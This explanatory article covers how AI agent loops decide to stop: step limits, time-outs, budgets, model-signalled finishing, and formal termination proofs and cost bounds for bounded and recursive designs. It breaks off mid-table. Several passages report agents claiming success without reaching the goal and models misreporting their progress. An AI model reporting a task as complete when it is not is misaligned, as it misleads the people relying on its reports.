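# Structural stopping conditions and learned termination in AI agents: what each can guarantee

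## What decides when an AI agent stops?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, such as repairing software or booking a flight, through a series of actions. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program sends it the task and a list of tools (operations the model may request, like reading a file or running a command), carries out the model's requests, and returns the results. This cycle is called the agent loop, and one pass through it is a step. Any result can lead to another request, so the loop has no built-in end, and whoever builds the agent has to provide a way for it to stop.

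An AI agent can stop because it reaches a finite limit, such as 20 steps, that a developer sets before the run and ordinary code enforces. It can also stop because the program treats some feature of the model's output as a sign that the work is over. Many agents combine the two. An agent that fails to stop keeps spending money and acting on files, databases and accounts. An agent that stops too early may report success when the task is only half done.

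### One run, step by step

The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the loop behind the coding tool Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first step, the model requests the test command, the program runs it, and three tests fail. In the second, the model requests the source file and its test file. In the third, it requests an edit and then another test run, and all three tests pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in plain text and requests no tool, so the program leaves the loop.

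This run ended because the fourth reply contained no tool request, not because the tests passed in the third step. If that reply had requested another tool, the loop would have continued even though the bug was already fixed. The loop would also have ended after two steps, with the bug still there, if the model had answered the three failures with a paragraph of advice.

In code, the decision to continue takes up two lines. Here is the loop in outline, with simplified names:

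```
step = 0
while step < 10:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    history.add(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        break
    history.add(run_tools(reply.tool_calls))
    step = step + 1
```

The `while` line compares a counter with a number the developer wrote. The `if` line checks the model's reply. Without the `if` line, every run would take exactly ten steps. A run would last as long as the model kept requesting tools if `while true` replaced the counter.

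Small differences in the `if` line can change when a run ends. *Loop Control*, a documentation page for Vercel's AI SDK (a toolkit for building agents in TypeScript), contains a hand-written loop with the same structure and also a limit of ten, but its `if` line ends the run as soon as a reply contains any text. Models can return text and a tool request together, in which case that loop would end before the tool's result reached the model.

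Some loops have no counter. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent repositories for loops that nothing effectively bounds. Their paper, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, reproduces one from a public project called bisheng. The loop continues while `finish_reason`, a field returned with the model's reply, is empty or equals "tool_calls". Each time the model requests a web search, the code adds the exchange to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop can exit, but Hou and colleagues do not count this as a deterministic bound because the model's output controls it.

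### Two tests for a stopping rule

Two questions separate these cases. Did someone fix the condition before the run began? And can the model's output change it?

A **structural stopping condition** is a finite limit that someone sets before the run and that code outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. **Learned termination** is stopping that depends on a model's output. It is called "learned" because training, rather than an explicit rule in the program, shaped when the model produces a closing message.

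A model's output changes a stopping condition, in the sense that matters here, only if it could postpone the stop beyond the declared limit. A model can nearly always end a run before the limit, and a wordy model uses up a budget of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter usage) sooner than a terse one, but neither of these postpones the stop.

| Stopping rule | Does someone fix it before the run? | Can the model's output postpone the stop? | Kind |
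|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Yes | No | Structural |
| Time-out | Yes | No, provided that code can interrupt a running tool | Structural |
| Token or money budget | Yes | No, apart from a small overshoot | Structural |
| "DONE" in the text | Only the wording of the marker | Yes, by omitting the marker | Learned |
| Finish call | Only the name of the tool | Yes, by not calling it | Learned |
| Reply without a tool call | Only the rule for reading replies | Yes, by requesting another tool | Learned |
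| Approval by a second model | Only the wording of the condition | Yes, through the transcript and the second model's verdict | Learned |
| Passing tests | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the tests | Yes, by not producing working code | Learned, with a check by code |

Four of these rows are less tidy than the table makes them look.

A time-out works only if the code can interrupt what the agent is doing. *Agent Loop*, from the documentation of another agent toolkit, Strands Agents, describes a background thread that cancels the agent after 30 seconds. The agent checks for the cancel signal at set points, such as just before it runs a tool. Once a tool is running, only the tool can respond to the signal. A tool that was not written to do so runs to completion, and if it hangs, the time-out does not stop it.

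An agent built with the Claude Agent SDK can exceed its budget because the SDK checks spending after each response arrives, when the token counts needed to calculate the cost become available. Spending can pass the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) spend before they stop. The cap is still a structural stopping condition, but the limit it enforces is slightly higher than the one the developer set.

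Approval by a second model is the easiest row to misread. Claude Code's `/goal` command lets a user write a condition for ending the work. According to Anthropic, each time the working model stops, a smaller, faster model reads the condition and the conversation so far and judges the condition not yet met, met, or impossible. This evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working model has put into the transcript. To bound a run, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The user sets that number in advance, but the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached it. If the evaluator undercounts, the run continues past 20 turns, so the clause is not a strict step limit. A user who wants a deterministic check can instead attach a script, which Claude Code runs at the same point.

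A loop that stops only when tests pass is not guaranteed to end, because the model may never find a fix that passes them. Tests resemble a structural stopping condition in that a developer can write them beforehand and ordinary code can run them, but whether they pass still depends on what the model writes. They are useful as a verifier, which is separate from the agent and accepts or rejects a claim that the work is complete.

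### What seventeen frameworks do

Developers often use a ready-made loop from a framework. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines the documentation and code of seventeen widely used frameworks to find out how the loop decides whether to continue after a reply and where the signal for that decision comes from. In thirteen of them, in their usual mode of use, the signal comes from the model. In three, it comes from the runtime, meaning the surrounding program. The last, CrewAI, documents a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion, and the paper leaves it unclassified. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than drawing a sample, so these counts don't estimate the share of deployed agents that work each way. They read the documentation in August and September 2026, and defaults can change.

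The model's signal takes three forms:

- **A text marker.** The program searches the reply for an agreed string. CAMEL, a framework for groups of agents, leaves its loop when the text contains CAMEL_TASK_DONE.
- **The presence of tool calls.** The loop continues while replies contain tool requests and ends at the first one without any, as in the auth.ts run. OpenAI's Agents SDK, the Claude Agent SDK and Vercel's toolkit all work this way.
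- **A dedicated finish call.** The model ends the run by calling a tool that exists for that purpose. In Hugging Face's smolagents the tool is named `final_answer`.

Although a finish call is more formal than a word in a paragraph, Wang and colleagues class it as a signal from the model rather than a runtime rule, because the program is still reading something the model generated. The same reasoning applies to a reply without tool calls, so every plain-language reply becomes a stop signal, even a question to the user.

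Wang and colleagues classify both hard caps and rules that read the program's recorded state as runtime-owned. LlamaIndex, for example, stops a workflow when one of its parts returns an object called a StopEvent. But a developer can write a workflow that returns the StopEvent when a model has judged an answer good enough, in which case the model's output indirectly controls the exit. "Runtime-owned" is therefore a wider class than "structural stopping condition", and of the survey's categories, only the hard cap is structural by construction.

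Hybrid frameworks offer more than one stopping mechanism. LangGraph lets developers write their own exit conditions and also includes a ready-made agent that stops when the model replies without calling a tool. Google's Agent Development Kit has offered an exit call that the model can issue, together with an optional cap. In a hybrid, the cap guarantees that the run ends. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) shows this with a rule that checks several signals in a fixed order, including a critic's feedback and an answer-quality score. The rule's last clause limits the number of rounds regardless of how the other signals are set, and the paper's proof of termination relies only on that clause.

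Some agents have a step limit by default and others don't, even within one toolkit. In Vercel's AI SDK, the agent type called ToolLoopAgent stops after 20 steps by default, and the toolkit logs a warning if that default cuts off a loop that could have continued. Vercel's *WorkflowAgent* documents a second type, for runs that must survive crashes and restarts. Its `generate()` method also stops after 20 steps, but its main method, `stream()`, has no default limit and continues until the model stops requesting tools or some other natural ending occurs. A developer who moves an agent from ToolLoopAgent to `stream()` can therefore lose the limit without changing any code about stopping. Vercel warns that a model that keeps requesting tools can then make an unlimited number of calls.

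Caps vary widely in other systems. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has a default cap of 5 iterations. Wang and colleagues read the source code of several deployed products and found a cap of 10 in the home-automation system Home Assistant and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. The Claude Agent SDK has no limit on steps or spending unless the developer sets one.

### Ending a run and finishing the work

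A working limit guarantees that the run will end, but not that the bug will be fixed. Two trivial programs show how different ending a run is from fixing the bug.

A **termination guarantee** is a statement that every run of a program ends within a stated number of steps or with a stated probability. A program that receives a task, prints "complete" and exits has a perfect termination guarantee, but its message is false whenever the task required any work.

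The second program works on the task forever and never prints anything. It has a perfect **completion guarantee**, which is a guarantee that any run ending as "complete" has met stated requirements. The guarantee holds only because no run of this program ever ends.

So neither guarantee implies the other, and an agent can have both and still be useless. A program that exits at once and prints nothing always terminates and never makes a false claim, but it does no work. To find out whether an agent usually gets the work done, one has to measure its performance.

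The auth.ts run shows the same gap in a working product. With a limit of two steps, the Claude Agent SDK would have stopped the run before the edit that fixed the bug. With a limit of three, the edit would have been made and all the tests would have passed, but the run would still have ended without a final answer, because the closing text reply also counts as a step. Both runs would have been truncated, meaning that a limit ended them before the agent had finished, and both would have returned the error result `error_max_turns`, even though only the second fixed the bug.

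GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of the Copilot coding assistant, describes separate events for the end of the loop and the completion of the task. The program emits `session.idle` whenever the loop ends. It emits `session.task_complete` only if the model explicitly signals that the task is complete, and GitHub describes this event as best-effort. In Copilot's unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without the model's signal, the program inserts a message telling the model that it has not yet marked the task as complete, and the loop starts again.

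Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands sets a run's status to FINISHED when the agent replies with text and no tool call. The code defines FINISHED as having completed the current task. It has a separate status, STUCK, for a run that cannot proceed, and uses it elsewhere. An agent that pauses mid-task to ask a question is therefore recorded as having completed its task. Such pauses are ordinary. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's own coding agent, notes that the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question to the user.

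*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a run succeeds only if a verifier confirms the goal. A production loop also exits when it reaches its step cap, the budget runs out, several steps pass without progress, or a fatal error occurs, but none of these counts as success. Most of the frameworks in the survey do not meet this standard in their usual mode of use, because they normally end a run when the model signals that it is finished. But Wang and colleagues found that almost every model they tested was unreliable at reporting its progress at some stage of a task.

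*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites some evidence of how much this gap affects results. In an experiment on embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, Chen and colleagues scored whether the environment had reached the goal separately from whether the agent ended its run correctly. Systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success, because some agents reached the goal without recognising or reporting it and others reported success without reaching it.

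## What does a step limit prove, and what does the proof assume?

A step limit guarantees that an agent loop makes no more than a stated number of passes, whatever the model writes. In the ten-step loop shown earlier, let m be the number of passes still allowed, which is 10 minus `step`. It starts at 10, and every complete pass adds 1 to `step`, which lowers m by 1. The loop begins another pass only while m is above 0. Since m reaches 0 after ten complete passes, the loop makes at most ten passes.

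A number like m is a **decreasing measure**, a whole number that falls with every step or recursive call and cannot fall below zero. It has to be a whole number because a quantity that halves at every step can keep falling forever without reaching zero. The bisheng loop has no decreasing measure because nothing in it counts down.

The proof in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* has the same form, with a counter that rises by one each round. It holds even if an adversary writes the drafts the loop revises.

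### The bounded fixpoint

Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file, with a line such as `maxSteps: 20`, and let a framework run the loop. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) gives such files a mathematical meaning and proves theorems about it. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus with added constructs for calling a model, calling a tool and repeating a step. A lambda calculus is a small formal language whose programs consist of functions and their applications, and "typed" means that every function has a declared kind of input and output.

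The construct for repeating is the bounded fixpoint, written fix_n. A fixpoint operator lets a function call itself, and the number n limits the repetition, so `maxSteps: 20` becomes fix_20. Two rules define how it runs:

```
fix_0 e v  →  v
fix_n e v  →  e (λx. fix_(n-1) e x) v        if n > 0
```

Here v is the current value, for example the conversation so far, and e is the body, the code for one step. The expression in brackets, referred to below as `self`, is a function that the body can call to continue the run. Under the first rule, a run whose limit is 0 returns the current value and stops. Under the second, the body runs once and receives a `self` whose limit is lower by one. Each use of the second rule is called an unfolding.

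Suppose an agent has a limit of 2 and its model never selects the `terminate` tool. The body runs on the starting value v0, calls the model and a tool, and passes the new value v1 to `self`. The limit is now 1, so the body runs again and passes v2 to `self`. The limit is now 0, so `self` returns v2, and the run ends after two unfoldings. If the model had selected `terminate` in the first unfolding, the body would have returned a value without calling `self`, and the run would have taken one unfolding.

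Liu's termination theorem covers every limit n, body e and value v. If every model call and tool call ends, the evaluation of fix_n e v ends within n unfoldings. The proof is by induction on n:

- If n is 0, the first rule returns v after no unfoldings.
- If n is above 0, the second rule takes one unfolding. The body calls `self` at most once, and by the induction hypothesis that call takes at most n − 1 unfoldings. The total is at most 1 + (n − 1) = n.

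The decreasing measure is n itself. A corollary applies the theorem to ReAct agents, which alternate between model reasoning and tool calls. It shows that an agent limited to n steps ends within n iterations, whether or not it ever calls `terminate`. Liu also shows that if no call costs more than c, the run costs at most n × c. For example, 20 steps at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20.

Liu wrote much of this theory in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The development has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, all proved. Liu's list of the checked results includes the termination theorem but not the cost bound. Coq checks that conclusions follow from premises, and one premise is an axiom that model and tool calls are total functions, which return a result for every input. Liu acknowledges that real services may not behave this way because of time-outs and rate limits.

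### What the caller receives

The corollary covers runs in which the agent never calls `terminate`. These runs end through the first rule, which returns whatever value the run has reached. The `terminate` tool is the identity function, so it also returns its input. The caller gets a string in both cases, and the string need not show whether the agent finished. If the limit stops a research agent after half its searches, the report it returns has the same type as a complete one.

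Liu's overview instead says that fix_0 reduces to a stuck term, an expression that yields no value. A caller could then recognise a truncated run, but in the formal rule and the proofs, fix_0 returns v. A developer can make truncation detectable within the calculus by storing a flag beside the value, setting it to "unfinished" at the start, and changing it only in the branch that terminates. The flag would then record that the model ended the run, but it would not guarantee that the task was complete.

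Ordinary code can directly return the reason a loop stopped. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) gives pseudocode for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The loop runs for at most T_max steps. It returns Success if the agent declares success and Failure if the steps run out first.

*Bounded Loops* separates five outcomes, and only DONE indicates anything about the work. DONE means that an independent check passed, and HALT means that the budget ran out before the check passed. PAUSE means that the run is waiting for someone's approval, and KILLED means that someone ended it with the kill switch. ERROR means that the check could not produce a verdict, so whether the work is good is unknown.

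### Calls that never return

The step counter increases only when a pass through the loop finishes. If a tool waits forever for a network reply, the loop stays inside one step and never reaches its limit, whether that limit is 20 or 20,000. A step limit therefore guarantees termination only if every model call and tool call also has a time-out that can interrupt it.

Retries lengthen the wait. *Bounded Loops* reports a formula from Wei's Graph Harness, a theoretical design in which an agent works through a fixed graph of tasks. If a task has a time-out of τ seconds and the program may retry it b times, the task takes at most τ × (b + 1) seconds, and the graph takes at most the sum of its tasks' limits. Similarly, a simple loop of 20 steps, each with one model call and one tool call, makes 40 calls. With a time-out of 60 seconds and two retries, each call can take up to 180 seconds, so the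 loop can take up to 7,200 seconds, or two hours, plus any pauses between retries.

Two hours may be far longer than the developer had in mind when choosing 20 steps, but it is a limit on running time, which the step limit alone did not provide.

### Steps that continue more than once

The induction also assumes that the body calls `self` at most once. An ordinary tool loop satisfies this premise. In Liu's translation of such a loop, the model's reply selects one branch, and each branch either runs a tool and then calls `self` once or returns without calling it.

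But the theorem claims to cover every body, and the typing rules do not enforce the premise. The rule for fix_n asks only that the body accept a function from some type to itself and return another function of that kind. It puts no limit on how often the body may use the function it receives. A body can call the model, pass the answer to `self`, and pass the result of that to `self` again:

```
λs. (lam p θ) » s » s
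```

In this notation, `lam p θ` is a model call with prompt p and settings θ, and `»` means "then". The expression satisfies the typing rules because each of its three parts takes a string and returns a string. With a limit of n, it takes one unfolding plus two runs with a limit of n − 1, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 unfoldings. A limit of 3 allows 7 model calls, and a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575. At $0.01 per call, 1,048,575 calls would cost more than $10,000, but the cost bound gives $0.20.

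The run still ends, because every call to `self` is given a smaller number. However, n limits how deeply the calls nest, not how many there are. Coq would reject the printed theorem for this body, so the version it checked presumably measures depth or includes the missing premise.

Other formal systems deal with the problem explicitly. *CrossCheck I* (2026), a logic for proving cost bounds on programs, has separate evaluation rules for loops, linear recursion (in which a function calls itself once) and branching recursion. In *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (2025), the typing rules derive a program's type and an upper bound on its cost, and the type checker compares that bound with a declared budget. Liu's types include no such bound, but Liu mentions types for cost prediction as a possible extension.

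In practice, branching occurs when agents start other agents. Suppose one agent starts two more, each of those starts two more, and so on through the tenth generation after the first. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 agents. If each has a limit of 20 steps, together they can take 40,940 steps without any agent exceeding its limit.

*Lea* (2026) describes an agent for formalising mathematics that can hand tasks to sub-agents running at the same time, each with its own turn budget. Each budget bounds only one sub-agent, so to bound the whole run, the program also needs a limit on how many sub-agents can start, or one budget shared by all agents. With a shared budget of 1,000 steps, an agent that gives 300 steps to each of two sub-agents keeps 400 for itself. The number of steps left across all agents is a decreasing measure, so the run cannot exceed 1,000 steps in total, however many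 sub-agents start.

Agents that run concurrently can overspend a shared budget. Two agents may each read a balance of $1.00 and then each make a call costing $0.80. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error in Python, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and deduct from it, prevented the overspending in all 30.

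Khan also built a Rust library that treats a budget as an affine value, meaning one that a program can use at most once. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends from it after handing it to a helper. The library still enforces the spending limit by subtraction while the agents run, because the compiler does not prove it. Giving `self` an affine type would supply the premise missing from Liu's theorem.

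### Limits inside limits

Nested limits multiply. Suppose a program runs an agent for up to 10 rounds, the agent takes up to 20 steps in each round, and a client library makes up to 3 attempts at each model call. Each limit looks small, and a developer may have set them in three different files, but together they allow 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 model calls.

*MerLean-Prover* (2026) runs one loop inside another. An inner agent writes a Lean proof of one statement and revises it until it compiles or a compile budget runs out. An outer loop keeps working through a plan of statements. After a failure, it can send the inner agent back to the same statement or have another agent revise the plan. The compile budget bounds only one attempt by the inner agent, so the whole run also needs a limit on the outer loop. The design provides for an external stop condition to set that limit.

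The inner counter goes back up whenever a new round begins, so it is not a decreasing measure for the whole run. The pair (outer rounds left, inner steps left) does decrease throughout, like a countdown timer whose minutes return to 59 only when the hours fall. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic: it compares the first numbers, and then the second numbers if the first are equal.

*Bounded Loops* needs a lexicographic measure for task graphs in which a late failure can reopen finished tasks, which Wei's design excludes. Reopening a task, which the paper calls a repair, restores the attempts that task had used. The measure is a pair, the number of repairs left and the number of attempts left, compared in that order. If the tasks allow M attempts in total without repairs, and the graph allows R repairs, a run makes at most (R + 1) × M attempts. With three tasks, four attempts per task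 and two repairs, a run can therefore make up to 36 attempts, compared with 12 if no repairs were allowed.

This proof depends on a single repair budget for the entire graph. If each task had its own repair budget, and reopening a task restored both that budget and its attempts, two tasks could keep reopening each other forever without running out of repairs. Each task would have a finite limit, but the run as a whole would have no effective bound because no structural stopping condition would cover the whole repeating path.

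### From steps to cost

The proof of Liu's cost bound counts at most one call per unfolding. But an unfolding of a ReAct agent contains a model call followed by a tool call, both of which can cost money under the theorem. The bound should therefore be n times the combined cost of a model call and a tool call, which can reach 2n × c. Liu's evaluation uses the doubled figure, allowing 40 calls for a research agent with a limit of 20 steps and giving $0.40, not $0.20, as an example of a maximum cost.

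The research agent made 15 calls. Another agent, with a limit of 10 steps, made 8 calls, and a third, with a limit of 5, made 3. All three stayed below n, so these runs satisfy both the correct bound and the incorrect one.

Even two calls per step can be an underestimate. In the auth.ts run, the model asked for two files in its second reply, and the program fetched both in one step. A step limit does not restrict how many tool calls the model can request in one reply, so a developer who pays for each tool call needs a separate limit on them.

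A larger error comes from treating the price of a model call as fixed. A model does not remember earlier calls, so the program normally sends it the whole history each time, and the history grows with every reply and tool result. If the first call reads a tokens and each step adds b, then n steps read

n × a + b × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. The second term contains n², so the cost of a long run is roughly quadratic: doubling the steps multiplies the tokens by almost four. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step, the totals are:

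| Steps | Tokens read in the last step | Tokens read in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,760,000 |
| 80 | 163,000 | 6,720,000 |

A developer who multiplies the first call by 20 expects 100,000 tokens, about a fifth of the true figure. The formula n × c still gives a valid upper limit if c is the number of tokens in the largest call, but calculating it requires knowing how long the history can become. Here the limit is 20 × 43,000 = 860,000 tokens, nearly twice what the run reads. Providers often charge less for text they have cached from an earlier call, which lowers the bill without changing how it grows. Shortening the history does change the growth. If the program never sends more than 20,000 tokens per call, for example because it replaces old messages with a summary, then 40 steps read at most 800,000 tokens, plus whatever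 it takes to write the summaries.

### Steps, seconds, tokens and money

A limit bounds only the quantity it counts:

| Limit on | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Passes through one loop | The length of each step, the text it reads, the tools it runs |
| Seconds | Elapsed time, if the program can interrupt every call | Spending, especially when several agents run at once |
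| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Time spent waiting for tools, and what the tools charge |
| Money | Charges that the program records | Waiting time, and charges that it does not record |

A step limit therefore bounds time only if each step has a maximum duration, and bounds cost only if each step has a maximum price. Some systems limit only the number of steps. According to *Bounded Loops*, an agent program that DeepSeek released in August 2026 limits the number of rounds and has no other limit on the run as a whole. The program's documentation lists budgets for tokens, money and elapsed time as future work.

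Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overran their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. A retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan selected the reports from public GitHub issues because something had gone wrong, so they show that overruns recur in independent projects, but not how common they are.

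A limit in one unit can imply a limit in another. If every model call costs at least a tenth of a cent, a budget of $5 allows at most 5,000 calls, plus any that the program makes before it records the last charge. The remaining budget, counted in tenths of a cent, is then a decreasing measure. But if the model runs on the developer's own computer and the program records its price as zero, the balance never falls and the agent can loop forever. A token budget avoids this problem because every model call reads some text, but it still cannot end a run in which a tool hangs.

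The conversion also depends on how the history grows. With the figures above, a budget of 500,000 input tokens allows 20 steps, while a budget of one million allows only 29.

The timing of the budget check also matters. The Claude Agent SDK checks after each response, while Khan's library checks before each call. The library estimates the call's highest possible cost, sets that amount aside, and refuses the call if the balance is too small. The default estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so the library may refuse a call that the budget would have covered.

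Even a cautious estimate requires a maximum length for the reply. Developers can usually set one, but reasoning models also produce hidden tokens that providers bill for and the ordinary output limit does not cover. Khan therefore excludes these models from the spending guarantee and recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls, such as a cap on reasoning tokens, with the library as a backup.

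## Can the task itself supply the bound?

A limit of 20 steps guarantees that a run ends, but the number 20 has nothing to do with the task. Some tasks provide a bound themselves. For example, to count the questions about places in a file of 3,000 questions, a program can repeatedly split the file in half until each piece is short enough for a model to read in one call. Each split makes the pieces shorter, so the splitting has to end, and the length of the pieces can serve as the decreasing measure.

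Two systems for reading very long texts differ on this point. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the model both writes the code that divides the text and decides when to stop. In λ-RLM, fixed code divides the text, and the model mostly answers questions about the small pieces.

### The open loop

A model can read only a limited amount of text, its context window, in one call. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gets around this limit by storing the text as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, and that code can send any part to another model call, or sub-call. The program runs the code, shows the model the beginning of the printed output, and prompts it for more code. These steps repeat in a `while True` loop that ends when a variable named `Final` has a value.

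Nothing in this loop makes the text smaller. The model's code can pass the whole text to a sub-call, or read the same page a hundred times. It can also contain an endless loop, in which case the current step never finishes. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that the RLM does not derive its stopping rule from the structure of its operations.

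Zhang and colleagues note that the context window limits the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens is full after 136 turns. But a single turn can launch any number of sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. In one run it had an answer after the first step, repeated the work five times, and then returned a different answer, which was wrong.

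Developers can cap the loop. The docs.rs documentation for *librlm 0.1.0*, a third-party implementation, lists defaults of 30 iterations and a recursion depth of 1. At depth 1, a sub-call is an ordinary model call that cannot start its own session. Neither cap limits how many sub-calls one iteration can make.

### Fixed operators

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's code with a small library of operators. SPLIT cuts a text into a given number of pieces, and PEEK copies out a passage. MAP applies a function to every piece, FILTER discards pieces that fail a test, and REDUCE combines the results. CONCAT joins strings, and CROSS forms every pair from two lists. The remaining operator is a call to the model.

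A run of λ-RLM goes as follows:

1. The program stores the text in a session, as an RLM does.
2. It shows the model the text's length and opening passage, and the model picks a task type from a fixed menu, such as search, classify, aggregate or summarise.
3. If the text fits in the context window, the program sends it to the model in one call and returns the answer.
4. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up how to combine results for that task type. It also sets k, the number of pieces per cut, and τ, the length at which cutting stops.
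5. The program runs a function like this one, here with k = 2 and τ = 8,000:

```
solve(text):
    if length(text) <= 8000:
        return ask_model(text)
    pieces = split(text, 2)
    results = map(solve, pieces)
    return combine(results)
```

The model can pick the wrong task type, and the answer may suffer. But every available type leads to a plan that ends, so a wrong choice cannot keep the run going forever.

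### Why the cutting ends

`solve` calls itself and has no counter, unlike the bounded fixpoint in Liu's λ_A, which counts down from a declared limit. It ends because the text runs out. Suppose the text has 128,000 tokens and the model's window holds 32,000:

| Cuts so far | Pieces | Tokens in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 128,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 8,000 |

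For a text of n tokens, the depth of the recursion is

d = ⌈log_k(n / τ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here n / τ is 16, which is 2 to the 4th power, so d is 4.

Roy and colleagues prove termination by induction on the size of the input, which they measure by its rank, the number of further cuts it needs:

- At rank 0, the text is no longer than τ. The program makes one model call, which ends by assumption.
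- At rank r above 0, SPLIT produces k pieces, each about 1/k as long as the text, so each has a lower rank. By the induction hypothesis, the calls on those pieces end. The operators also end, so the whole call does.

The kind of branching that broke Liu's cost bound is harmless here because the two recursive calls in `solve` divide the text between them. Every row of the table adds up to 128,000 tokens, and the number of pieces never exceeds n × k / τ.

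### What the splitter must do

The proof assumes that model calls end on any input that fits the window, and that every other operator always returns a result. It also requires k to be at least 2 and τ to be no larger than the window. In practice τ has to be somewhat smaller, because the program adds instructions to each piece before sending it.

It also assumes that SPLIT makes the pieces shorter, which is easy to break by accident. A developer may make neighbouring pieces overlap so that no sentence is lost at a boundary. If SPLIT halves the text and then adds 5,000 tokens from the other side of the cut, a piece of 10,000 tokens becomes two pieces of 10,000 tokens. With a threshold of 8,000, the program never stops cutting. A splitter that cuts only between files fails in the same way on a single file of 30,000 tokens.

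### Counting calls before the run

Theorem 1 in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* gives the number of model calls as exactly k^d + 1. The example takes 17 calls, one for each of the 16 pieces and one to pick the task type. A slightly longer text can require many more calls. At 130,000 tokens, four cuts leave pieces of 8,125 tokens, so the program cuts a fifth time and makes 33 calls.

The count is exact only if the program keeps every piece and combines the results with ordinary code. When FILTER discards pieces, the program makes fewer calls. For a summary, the model must combine the results, and if it performs all 15 joins in the example, the total rises from 17 calls to 32. A developer can still calculate a maximum before the run begins.

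The cost follows a recurrence, where T(n) is the cost for n tokens and C is the cost of one join:

T(n) = k × T(n / k) + C

In the example, T(128,000) = 2 × T(64,000) + C, which expands to 4 × T(32,000) + 3C and eventually to 16 × T(8,000) + 15C. If a call on 8,000 tokens costs one cent and joining is free, the run costs $0.16 plus the price of picking the task type. The paper's general formula replaces 16 with n × k / τ, which is 32 here, giving $0.32. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the cost of an agent that rereads its whole history at every step grows roughly quadratically.

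Roy and colleagues also prove that k = 2 gives the lowest cost, but their proof minimises the general formula rather than the actual cost. Cutting the example directly into 16 pieces needs the same 16 calls as repeated halving, but only one join. If a join costs c for each piece it combines, as the theorem assumes, joining costs 16c in total, compared with 30c for repeated halving. The planner in the paper's appendix uses a different rule, and a worked example there cuts the text into five. The choice does not affect termination, which holds for any k of 2 or more.

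### A certain ending and an uncertain answer

Suppose the model handles each piece correctly 95% of the time, errors on different pieces are independent, and combining never introduces a mistake. The probability that all 16 pieces are correct is then 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. The run is certain to end, but these assumptions guarantee only about a 44% chance of a correct final answer.

The theorem as printed uses the exponent n × k / τ = 32 and gives only 0.19. Both figures are valid lower bounds, and 0.44 comes from an earlier line of the same proof. Longer texts weaken the bound quickly:

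| Tokens | Pieces | Bound at 95% per piece | Bound at 99% per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 256,000 | 32 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 512,000 | 64 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

Roy and colleagues' bound on worst-case accuracy declines exponentially with input length, because its exponent is the number of pieces, which grows in proportion to the text. They say that worst-case accuracy declines slowly, as a power of the input length, while the accuracy of a single direct call declines exponentially. That contrast does not follow from their theorem, though it would if the exponent were the depth, which is 4 in the example.

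Real accuracy can be much higher than the bound. If the task is to decide which of two categories is more common, a miscount in one piece will often leave the answer unchanged. In a search for a single phrase, most pieces don't contain the phrase.

The bound can also be too optimistic. If errors aren't independent, the guaranteed figure drops to 0.20, the value when no two errors occur in the same run. The theorem also counts only one possible combining error per level, but the example has 15 joins on 4 levels. If each join is 99% reliable, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.96 for four joins and 0.86 for fifteen.

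### How the two systems compare

Roy and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on four kinds of task: finding a phrase in a long text (S-NIAH), labelling and counting entries (OOLONG), listing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs), and answering questions about a code repository (CodeQA). λ-RLM scored higher than the ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons. Its mean score was 45.5%, against 26.1% for the RLM, and it cut average latency by a factor of up to 4.1.

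The weakest models gained the most. λ-RLM won all 12 comparisons with the small models, 11 of 12 with the medium ones, and 6 of 12 with the strong ones. Small models write faulty code, and λ-RLM does not ask them for any. The seven losses were:

| Task | Model | RLM | λ-RLM | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Llama-405B | 52.4 | 49.8 | Inventive pattern searches |
| OOLONG | Llama-405B | 63.8 | 61.7 | Batch sizes adapted to the text |
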